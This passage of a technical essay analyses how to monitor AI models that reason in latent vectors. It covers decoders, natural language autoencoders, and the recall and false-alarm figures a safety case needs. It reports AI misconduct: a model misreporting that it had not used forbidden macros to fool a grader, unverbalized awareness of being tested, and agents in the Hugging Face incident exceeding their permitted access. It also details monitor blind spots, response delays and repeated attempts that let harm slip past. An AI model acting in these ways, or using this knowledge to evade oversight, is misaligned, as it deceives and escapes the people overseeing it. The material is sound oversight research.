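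To check this at scale, they took a known correct solution and searched for its numbers among the ten most probable tokens at each position, working back from the answer. The search could also use numbers from the question. It found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model. When they searched for solutions to other problems instead, they found them at most 8% of the time, so chance alone does not explain the result. Longer solutions were harder to recover. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

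A monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that works without one. In another problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. One thought decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. To find out which, the researchers change the numbers in the problem and decode the thought again. It decodes to 16 when the 5 becomes a 6, and still to 17 when only the 10 changes, to 20, which fits 22 − 5 but not 5 + 22 − 10.

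With the GPT-2 Coconut model, this method found a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It found full chains much less often for incorrect answers, with rates up to 62 percentage points lower. It also did worse on a larger Coconut model.

The second method is specific to mathematics because of what it requires:

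- The reasoning divides into steps, and each step has one fixed result.
- The possible operations are few and known. The lens hardly ever reveals a plus or minus sign, so the method has to try all four operations.
- Every value is a single token, and no two values are the same.
- Every step depends on something in the prompt that researchers can change.

An agent's decision to log in with a stolen password meets almost none of these conditions. No formula produces the decision, and many steps could explain a result that is just "yes" or "no". Dilgren and Wiegreffe say they have not shown that the models use the steps the researchers found. They also warn that the thoughts may be readable only because these models learned from written solutions.

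The lens also can't show a concept that takes more than one token, such as "steal the weights". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) presents a readout that scores whole phrases against a latent state. But the readout draws its candidate phrases partly from the surrounding text, and a model that reasons in vectors produces less text. Even for single tokens, Chang and colleagues found that the lens's top token matched the corresponding written step only 38% of the time.

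### Decoders that train with the model

Coconut's training never required a thought to contain the step it replaced. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add that requirement. During training, a second language model, the decoder, receives one continuous thought and has to write out the matching step, such as "12 × 3 = 36". The penalty for doing this badly is

step loss = −Σₖ Σₜ ln p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ₜ₋₁),

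where zₖ is the k-th thought and yₖ,ₜ is the t-th token of the k-th written step. If a step has three tokens and the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the step adds −ln(0.36), or 1.02. The optimizer reduces this loss by adjusting the reasoning model as well as the decoder, so the thoughts themselves become easier to decode.

Wei and colleagues cared more about improving accuracy than readability. When they gave Coconut five thoughts, training collapsed. The thoughts became nearly identical, lost the arithmetic operators and held mostly numbers. The extra loss prevented this and raised the GPT-2 model's accuracy on grade-school math from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained with CODI, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%, still below the 71.7% for written reasoning. Making thoughts readable therefore doesn't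 have to make a model worse, at least in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues discard the decoder after training, but a developer could keep it to translate thoughts for a monitor.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether such translations help a monitor. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models to rely on hints. They then added a hint to each question in which the user suggests the correct answer, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The table gives AUROC for the SIM-CoT models. The familiar-data figures are calculated from the published scores on new data and the published drops.

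| What the monitor reads | Math, familiar data | Math, new data | Common sense, familiar data | Common sense, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| The decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| The logit lens's text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Latent states at the answer (a probe) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The decoder's text added almost nothing to the answer. The logit lens's text helped only on familiar math problems. On common-sense questions, the decoder wrote the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every thought.

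Part of the problem may be that the latent thoughts contain little to translate. Ferreira and colleagues point out that models often don't need them for question answering. The training method is also limited, because the decoder learns to write the steps that people supplied and has no correct translation to learn from when a plan is unlike any of those steps. To train it to translate harmful reasoning, a developer would need written examples of that reasoning, matched to the latent thoughts that replace them.

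### Asking questions about a latent state

The next kind of verbalizer takes in a latent state and a question about it, and writes an answer. For example, a person can ask whether the model suspects it is being tested. Researchers call some of these verbalizers activation oracles.

The reader model's training data come from conversations in which the answer is already known. In one example, a user tells an assistant to build a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The reader model gets a latent state from the conversation, a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer, which mentions the paradoxes. Researchers hope that, after enough examples, it can also answer questions whose answers nobody knows. That is a large step, because its training covers only questions that people could answer some other way.

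In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained readers of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% in either direction. The readers also confidently made up answers. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one explained that users had picked a certain brand name because it was memorable. The researchers used a minimal training recipe, which they say probably made both problems worse.

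They also point out that a reader can guess the answer from the question itself. For example, a reader asked whether an agent is planning to steal a password could plausibly answer "yes" without getting any information from the vector.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, split the job between two models to make such inventions easier to catch. One reconstructs the source text from the latent state, and the other answers questions using only that reconstruction, which people can inspect. Across six kinds of text, this approach recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail.

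### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

Natural Language Autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need neither questions nor known answers. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in one latent state, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimize

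L = E[‖h − R(V(h))‖²],

where h is the original latent state, V(h) is the verbalizer's description, R(V(h)) is the rebuilt vector, and E is the average over many latent states and descriptions. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average latent state. Suppose that guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.80, and the autoencoder reduces this to 0.24. The FVE is then 1 − 0.24/0.80, or 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

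The formula doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector, with a penalty if the verbalizer drifts too far from its starting point.

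The two copies might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers think a code would probably emerge with enough optimization.

### What the autoencoders found in Claude

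Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used autoencoders to look for signs that the model recognized it was being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description at each token, and counted a transcript as test-aware if any description indicated that awareness. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test, and written suspicion exceeded 5% on only one evaluation.

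In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions showed awareness in 16% of cases on a test of destructive behavior while coding, though the model never wrote about that awareness. The rate was 26% on problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measured rate of test awareness changed when the model's belief that it was being tested should have changed. The rate stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic. It rose on all six evaluations where they added a vector associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. The second check leaves the prompt unchanged, but it also puts the expected signal into the state that the verbalizer reads. The researchers conclude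 that autoencoders can detect unwritten awareness, but that the rates are useful only for comparison, so a measured rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

The exception among the 16 is a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. In this test, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the suspicion appeared, and even descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention it. If a thought doesn't appear in the descriptions, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't have it.

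The autoencoders also helped explain misbehavior. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. The autoencoders described the line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model had not written this anywhere. In a separate exercise, Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model with a planted hidden motive. When the auditor had no access to the training data, it found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one.

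That improvement helps an investigator who can try many times, but a monitor must catch most harmful cases on the first attempt. Success also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The text from autoencoders that read a later layer described the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

Descriptions of a model's latent states can also bring out information that the model can't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a writer's age group and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions of its own latent states than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so some of this advantage may disappear when the model reading the text is more capable.

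### Invented content

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, a verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that general topics were correct about 64% of the time, and specific quotes or numbers only 24%. If a description made five general claims and their errors were independent, all five would be true only about one time in nine.

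Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims recur more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also usually hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy for checking individual claims. The researchers therefore recommend reading for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method.

This advice suits an audit, where researchers have time to follow up a lead, but it is harder to apply in a monitor. These error rates cover only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's intentions. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts also produces less text to check claims against.

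Further training can correct some errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training that used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and most other abilities were unaffected. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Because a verbalizer can avoid false claims by being vague, a test has to measure how much its descriptions reveal as well as how often they are wrong.

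### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards any description that lets the reconstructor find the right vector, even a false one. Similarly, directions to "the tall building with the green roof" may lead a visitor to the right place even if the roof is blue.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference on one published autoencoder, using the reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the correct description above a version with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the true rate could plausibly be between about 47%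 and 74%. The false claims were about the conversation, so this was an easier test than judging claims about what the model intended.

In the password example, the agent might only consider logging in, or it might decide to do it. Accurate descriptions of these two runs might differ in a single claim. An autoencoder that can't reliably get that claim right can't reliably tell the runs apart, even if it describes their topic well. Denamganaï suggests training autoencoders to prefer true descriptions to similar but false ones, which would target this weakness.

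The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which researchers edit the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its latent state mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and its habit to a house in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So at least some of what a description contains corresponds to something that drives the model's behavior. To support the safety case's relevance claim, a developer would need this kind of evidence for plans to cause harm.

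*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses the lack of known answers by using stories and market scenes built from fixed templates. The researchers know exactly what each latent state contains, so they can check a description claim by claim. This method can't check descriptions of real intentions, because no such template exists for them.

### What the words leave out

A latent state may also contain information that no verbalizer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. The model may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it in the latent states. The researchers are unsure how often this matters and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. But auditors can't easily tell what their tools missed, and further training may change how a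 model represents a concept.

The descriptions can leave out even a concept that has a good name. If an intention accounts for 1% of the variation in the latent states, describing it perfectly would raise the FVE by at most 0.01, and quoting a few more words of the prompt might raise it by more. Consistent with this, Bazzani and Mossing found that as training continued, reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became less informative about the technique behind a math answer and the period of a book. A developer who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction could therefore end up with a worse monitor.

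They found no lasting improvement on a test closer to intent, which was to tell from a description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped rising early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. One possible reason is that a latent state contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### The cost of describing every thought

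An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each latent state. If a model used 1,000 continuous thoughts on a task, a verbalizer as large as the model itself would have to write 500,000 tokens to describe them all. OpenAI's current monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it oversees. With that share of computing power, a developer could describe roughly one in every 2,500 thoughts.

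Averaging neighboring states before describing them takes less compute, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it helps with some signals and hurts with others. A secret word that showed up mainly at one position became fainter as the averaging window grew. Signs that a model internally represented its own claims as invented became clearer, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Describing only the thoughts that a probe flagged would also reduce compute and give reviewers text to read, but it couldn't recover cases that the probe missed.

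All of these autoencoder results come from models that reason in text. The initial training relies on summaries of the text leading up to each latent state, and there is no such text for a continuous thought that follows a hundred others. A developer could train the verbalizer at positions where the model reads or writes words, then apply it to continuous thoughts. The developer would have to test whether the descriptions are still accurate there, using thoughts whose content is known.

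## How much recall is needed against repeated attempts

Testers usually measure recall on individual examples, but a safety case has to cover everything a model does over months of use. The two-part argument for CoT monitoring needs a monitor that flags planning for a catastrophe, but Schulz leaves the required reliability to other work. The recall needed depends on how often the model tries to cause harm and what the developer does after a flag.

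An attempt here is a run in which the model has decided on a harmful act, and r is the chance that the monitor flags it. There could be many attempts even if they are a small share of runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level in that time. But if one trajectory in a million were a genuine attempt, 20 million would contain about 20.

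### When a flag only blocks the attempt

Suppose a flag stops the harmful act, but the model keeps working and may try again. If the monitor's misses are independent, it catches n attempts in a row with probability rⁿ. The chance that it misses at least one is

1 − rⁿ.

| Recall | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
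| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

When the risk of missing at least one of n attempts is small, it is roughly n × (1 − r), where r is the monitor's recall. The highest acceptable miss rate is therefore roughly the risk limit divided by the number of attempts. Keeping the risk under 1% over 1,000 attempts requires a recall of about 99.999%, or one miss in 100,000.

A developer can also lower n. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorized messages to one another. Removing tasks that may be impossible would probably have prevented many attempts without requiring a better monitor.

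*Safety Cases* (2024), a general framework for arguing that an AI system is safe, starts from an equivalent formula but rejects it as naive, because a developer who sees a failed attempt will react, which lowers the chance that later attempts succeed.

### When the first flag ends all attempts

In the framework, this reaction is the developer's response policy. Under the strict policy used as an example, the developer withdraws all its AI systems after a single clear and competent attempt, until somebody approves the safety case again. Harm then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the monitor catches one.

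Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the monitor misses it. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The monitor catches it, with probability r, and everything stops.
- The monitor misses it and it succeeds, with probability (1 − r)s.
- The monitor misses it and it fails anyway, with probability (1 − r)(1 − s), and the model can try again.

After a missed failure, the model is back where it started. If it always tries again, the total chance of harm, H, therefore satisfies H = (1 − r)s + (1 − r)(1 − s)H, which gives

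H = (1 − r)s / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)).

*Safety Cases* writes the same result as P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]. With 99% recall and s = 0.5, H is 0.005 / 0.995, or about 0.5%. Even if every missed attempt succeeds, H is only 1%, however many attempts the model would have made. If each flag blocked only the attempt it caught, the same monitor would probably miss at least one of 100 attempts.

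This advantage disappears if the developer keeps restarting the model. Suppose every missed attempt succeeds, and the developer restarts the model after each flag, up to w times, without fixing the cause. If the monitor's recall is r, the risk that an attempt eventually succeeds is 1 − rʷ⁺¹. At 99% recall and ten restarts, that is 10.5%.

The Hugging Face incident shows how this can happen. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent's forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI stopped the evaluations only after an alert on 19 July, six days after the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before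 Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Better recall would not have helped on 27 June or 5 July, because the tools raised alerts on both dates.

### When harm takes several unnoticed steps

Some harm requires the model to get past the monitor more than once. Stealing customer records might take three steps: copying a password, logging in with it and downloading the files. If any flag ends the whole plan and the misses are independent, the chance that the monitor misses all k steps is

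(1 − r)ᵏ.

With 99% recall and three steps, that is one in a million. A recall of only 78.5% would keep the risk at 1%.

The risk here also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only blocks one step and the model can try each step up to t times, its chance of getting through all k steps is (1 − rᵗ)ᵏ, where r is the recall. With 99% recall and three steps, allowing 100 tries at each step instead of one raises the risk from one in a million to about one in four.

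### Shared blind spots

Multiplying miss rates is valid only if a miss at one step makes a miss at the next no more likely. Suppose instead that 0.5% of plans are of a kind that the monitor can't recognize at all, so it misses every step of them. It misses another 0.5% of steps at random, so its recall is still about 99%. The chance that it misses all three steps is now

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005³ ≈ 0.5%,

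which is 5,000 times the figure for independent misses.

Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events which disable all the redundant components at once. Here it is 0.5, because half the misses come from the blind spot. The beta factor is still the default way to model such failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). One scoring method appears in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a paper on nuclear power plants. It grades a system in eight categories, and the possible results run from 0.001 to 0.3. At 99% recall, these values would have the following effect on a three-step plan:

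| Beta factor | Chance that the monitor misses all three steps |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent misses) | 1 in a million |
| 0.001 | 11 in a million |
| 0.3 | 3,000 in a million |
| 0.5 | 5,000 in a million |

Nobody has established a beta factor for latent-thought monitors, and hardware scores may be a poor guide to it. But even the best hardware score would make the three-step risk 11 times what the simple formula gives.

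Average recall is therefore a poor guide to the risk from multi-step plans. In the example, eliminating either all the random misses or the blind spot would raise recall from 99% to 99.5%. Eliminating the random misses would leave the three-step risk at 0.5%, while eliminating the blind spot would cut it to about one in eight million.

A monitor that misses a plan from one copy of a model is especially likely to miss similar plans from other copies. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to represent the same kind of plan in the same way, and the monitor applies the same calculation to each of them. Continuous thoughts can make this worse. Copies that reason in text pick their words partly at random, so one may write down something incriminating that another leaves out. But two copies of a Coconut model with the same input produce the same vectors and get the same score.

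Using a different model as a second monitor helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys, but independent errors would almost never overlap this much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two related Meta models that gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. Models from different companies share errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.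 These studies tested answers to questions and forecasts, so they don't show how often monitors miss the same harmful acts, but they do make independence a poor default assumption.

Correlated misses aren't always bad. Recall is 99% throughout the next table. In the right-hand column, there is a 0.5% chance that all of a model's attempts fall in the monitor's blind spot, and the remaining misses are random.

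| Setting | Risk with independent misses | Risk with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A flag only blocks the act, 100 attempts | 63% | 40% |
| The first flag ends all attempts, and a tenth of missed attempts succeed | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Harm takes three unnoticed steps | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

When a flag only blocks the attempt, correlation lowers the chance of at least one miss because it bunches the misses together. The monitor misses an average of one attempt in 100 in both columns. Independent misses are usually spread across many deployments, with one or two in each, while a blind spot leads to 100 misses in a few deployments and fewer in the others. Bunching is an improvement if a single miss is as disastrous as 100, but it doesn't change the average harm if each miss adds the same amount. The benefit also shrinks if the model's attempts vary, because they are then less likely to fall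 inside or outside the blind spot together.

Even if the first flag would end all further attempts, a model whose attempts fall in the monitor's blind spot can keep failing unnoticed until it succeeds. *Safety Cases* points out that the model might also learn from those failures, so s can rise from one attempt to the next. Under the framework, testers could allow for this by giving the model a generous number of failed practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

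The size of a blind spot is much harder to estimate than recall. Engineers have the same difficulty with hardware. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes that they generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate and very little about common causes. A recall test that scores each step separately can't distinguish a blind spot from scattered misses. The developer would have to test complete plans and count how often the monitor misses every step in a plan.

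### Delay and parallel copies

All the formulas so far assume that a flag arrives before the act. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents, as SecurityBrief New Zealand describes it, reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, and checks before the agent acts are still only a possible future improvement. A late flag can prevent further attempts, but it can't undo the one it describes. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and a flag afterward ends all later attempts, the chance of harm is

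s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)).

With 99% recall and s = 0.1, this risk is 10.1%, about 100 times the risk when the flag arrives in time to block the act. Perfect recall would only reduce the 10.1% to 10%.

Often the response will be in time for some attempts and too late for others. If a monitor has 99% recall and the response is in time for 90% of the attempts it flags, the effective recall is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%. Raising the monitor's recall to 100% would add less than one percentage point, so the developer should focus on reducing the response delay first.

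Whether a given delay is acceptable depends on how long the harm takes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that the developer needs a month to react, so it must show that the risk will stay under the threshold for the coming month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in. It is more reasonable for their subject, inexperienced people misusing an AI assistant, because they define a misuse attempt as taking more than two weeks. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters.

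Clymer and colleagues also test part of the response separately from the detector. In their main test, testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, and the developer increases each tester's score by the time they would have lost to a ban. Another team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. A developer could similarly test a latent-thought monitor by measuring recall in runs that continue after a flag, timing the response in drills, and combining the results.

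*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, describes a similar effect of response time. The same components meet an illustrative safety target if crews repair them within a day but miss it if repairs take a week.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) allows about an hour for an alert and a decision to pause, but many copies of a model can make many attempts in that time. Suppose 500 copies each make an attempt every five hours, for a total of 100 an hour. If staff pause the copies an hour after the monitor's first flag, the copies make about 100 more attempts during that hour. If each flag blocks its own attempt and every missed attempt succeeds, the delay raises the chance of at least one success at 99% recall from 1% to 64%. With that delay, pausing at the first flag offers hardly more protection than only blocking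 flagged attempts.

*Safety Cases* warns of a more extreme version, in which many systems act at once so that developers have no time to respond. The developer would then have to rely on blocking each act, limiting how many copies have dangerous permissions, or pausing the systems automatically. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if staff don't answer an alert quickly.

### Required recall by setting

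The table shows the recall needed to keep the total risk at 1%. Every missed attempt succeeds unless the row says otherwise.

| Setting | Required recall |
|---|---|
| A flag only blocks the act, 100 attempts | 99.99% |
| A flag only blocks the act, 1,000 attempts | 99.999% |
| The first flag ends all attempts | 99% |
| The first flag ends all attempts, and a tenth of missed attempts succeed | 91% |
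| The first flag leads to a pause, but 100 more attempts come first | 99.99% |
| Three unnoticed steps, independent misses, any flag ends the plan | 78.5% |
| The same three steps, with half the misses in a shared blind spot | 98% |
| Flags arrive after the act, and a tenth of attempts succeed | No recall is enough |

The required recall depends as much on the response to a flag as on the detector. Google's selected probe flagged 91% of short prompts asking for help with a cyberattack. A latent-thought monitor with that recall for harmful intent would just meet the limit if the first flag stopped all further attempts and only a tenth of missed attempts succeeded. If each flag blocked only the flagged act, the monitor would have an 85% chance of missing at least one of 20 attempts. A developer that quotes a recall figure in a safety case should therefore also commit to a response policy, including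 the conditions for a restart.

### Harm too severe for a single miss

A 1% risk is far too high for the worst outcomes. US nuclear regulators use guidelines of about one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation, and aviation guidance sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures, as *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* notes. Buhl and colleagues' example limit was one in ten million per year. If a model made one attempt a year and every missed attempt succeeded, the monitor would need 99.99999% recall to meet that limit. No practical number of test cases could demonstrate recall that high.

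Aviation engineers also support their figure by combining calculated probabilities with other kinds of assurance, rather than by flying a billion hours without a failure. A developer could likewise divide the limit among several safeguards. Suppose the chance that the model makes an attempt in a given year is one in 1,000, the monitor misses one attempt in 100, and other defenses let one missed attempt in 100 succeed. The chance of a successful attempt that year is then one in ten million, with a monitor of only 99% recall.

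However, each number in that product has to be conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed, as in the rule in *Safety Cases* for combining claims. The relevant recall is therefore for a model that turned harmful despite its training. Such a model may differ from the ones in the test, perhaps in ways that also affect the monitor. If the monitor caught only 80% of its attempts, the total risk would be 20 times the limit. For harm on this scale, the developer would probably gain more by reducing s, for example by requiring a person to approve the few irreversible actions, than by trying to add another decimal place to the recall.

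## False alarms, base rates and the cost of review

A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall, so a recall target means little without a limit on false alarms. When harm is rare, that limit has to be very strict.

### How many flags are real

Precision is the share of flags that point to real harm. It depends on the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the base rate b:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

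Suppose a developer runs 10 million trajectories a day and one in a million is harmful. A monitor with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags about 10 harmful trajectories a day, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is roughly 0.1%. The same monitor looks very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| Half of all cases (a balanced test set) | 99.9% |
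| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% |

Raising recall to 100% would add only one true flag every ten days, whereas cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten would remove 9,000 false alarms a day. For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate.

If a person needs ten minutes to check a flag, 10,000 flags a day would take about 1,670 hours of review each day, which is full-time work for about 208 people. Anthropic's reviewers, at roughly thirty summaries a week, would need about 45 years to review one week of these flags.

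The developer also has to guess the base rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. If one trajectory in a million is harmful, a deployment with 10,000 trajectories a day would produce one harmful case every 100 days on average, and the monitor might miss it. Test results are an unreliable substitute. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", which involves reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. A base rate taken from such tests would be too high, so the developer would overestimate the monitor's precision.

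### Thousands of scores per trajectory

The false-positive rate in the formula applies to whole trajectories, but a probe on continuous thoughts produces a score at every step. If each harmless step has a chance a of a false flag, and the steps are independent, the chance that a harmless trajectory of n steps gets at least one is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a per-step false-alarm rate of a = 1 in 10,000, a trajectory of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a false flag, and one of 10,000 steps has a 63% chance. If all 10 million daily trajectories were that long, the monitor would wrongly flag 6.3 million a day. Reducing the rate to 0.1% per trajectory would require a per-step rate of about one in ten million. The developer can't solve this by exempting long tasks, since those give an agent the most opportunity to do harm.

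A CoT monitor has fewer chances to raise a false alarm because it gives one verdict per stretch of text. NDTV Profit reports that, for its most sensitive internal traffic, OpenAI runs its reviewer model at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work. A task with 20 such checks could keep its overall false-alarm rate within 0.1% if each check had a rate of one in 20,000. That is still demanding, but it is 500 times the rate of one in ten million.

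Pooling the scores can reduce the problem. The developer can flag a trajectory only when several steps cross the threshold, instead of when any single step does. How much this helps depends on whether false flags are scattered or clustered. In the right-hand column below, each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next step, and the average number of false flags is unchanged.

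| Rule for flagging a trajectory of 10,000 steps | Harmless trajectories flagged, independent steps | Harmless trajectories flagged, clustered steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any one step | 63% | 39% |
| Any six steps | 0.06% | 3% |
| Two steps in a row | 0.01% | 22% |

Clustering is the more realistic assumption for continuous thoughts, because the model computes each one from those before it, and a harmless but suspicious-looking topic can persist for many steps. If flags cluster, requiring two in a row is nearly useless, even though it looks like the best rule when steps are assumed to be independent. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate on complete trajectories of realistic length rather than calculate it from a per-step rate. The stricter rules also lower recall, because they miss a plan that shows up at only one step.

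### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC, the usual summary of a probe's accuracy, hides this problem. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, so it is an equally weighted average of recall over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. A developer who can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% will use only the leftmost thousandth of the curve.

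Two invented monitors show how far apart the measures can be:

- Monitor A scores every harmful case above 99.9% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 0.1%. Its AUROC is 0.999.
- Monitor B scores 90% of the harmful cases above every harmless one, and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.95.

Monitor B catches 90% of harmful cases with no false alarms. With monitor A, reviewers starting from the highest scores would have to read 10,000 harmless trajectories each day before reaching a harmful one. A developer who chose by AUROC would still pick monitor A.

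Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a better measure, but the rate has to suit the deployment. Several of the probe studies use 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day in this example.

### Cascades

Developers deal with the volume by arranging monitors in a cascade. A monitor that uses little compute scores everything, and one that uses more checks only what the first flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 object detector discarded most of the negative examples in a first layer that needed little compute.

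Suppose the monitor above is a probe, and its flags go to a second-stage reader that keeps 95% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones. An investigator, human or automated, then reviews the remaining flags, keeping 95% of the true ones and clearing 90% of the false ones.

| After this stage | True flags per day | False flags per day | Overall recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 9.9 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
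| Reader | 9.4 | 100 | 94% | 9% |
| Investigator | 8.9 | 10 | 89% | 47% |

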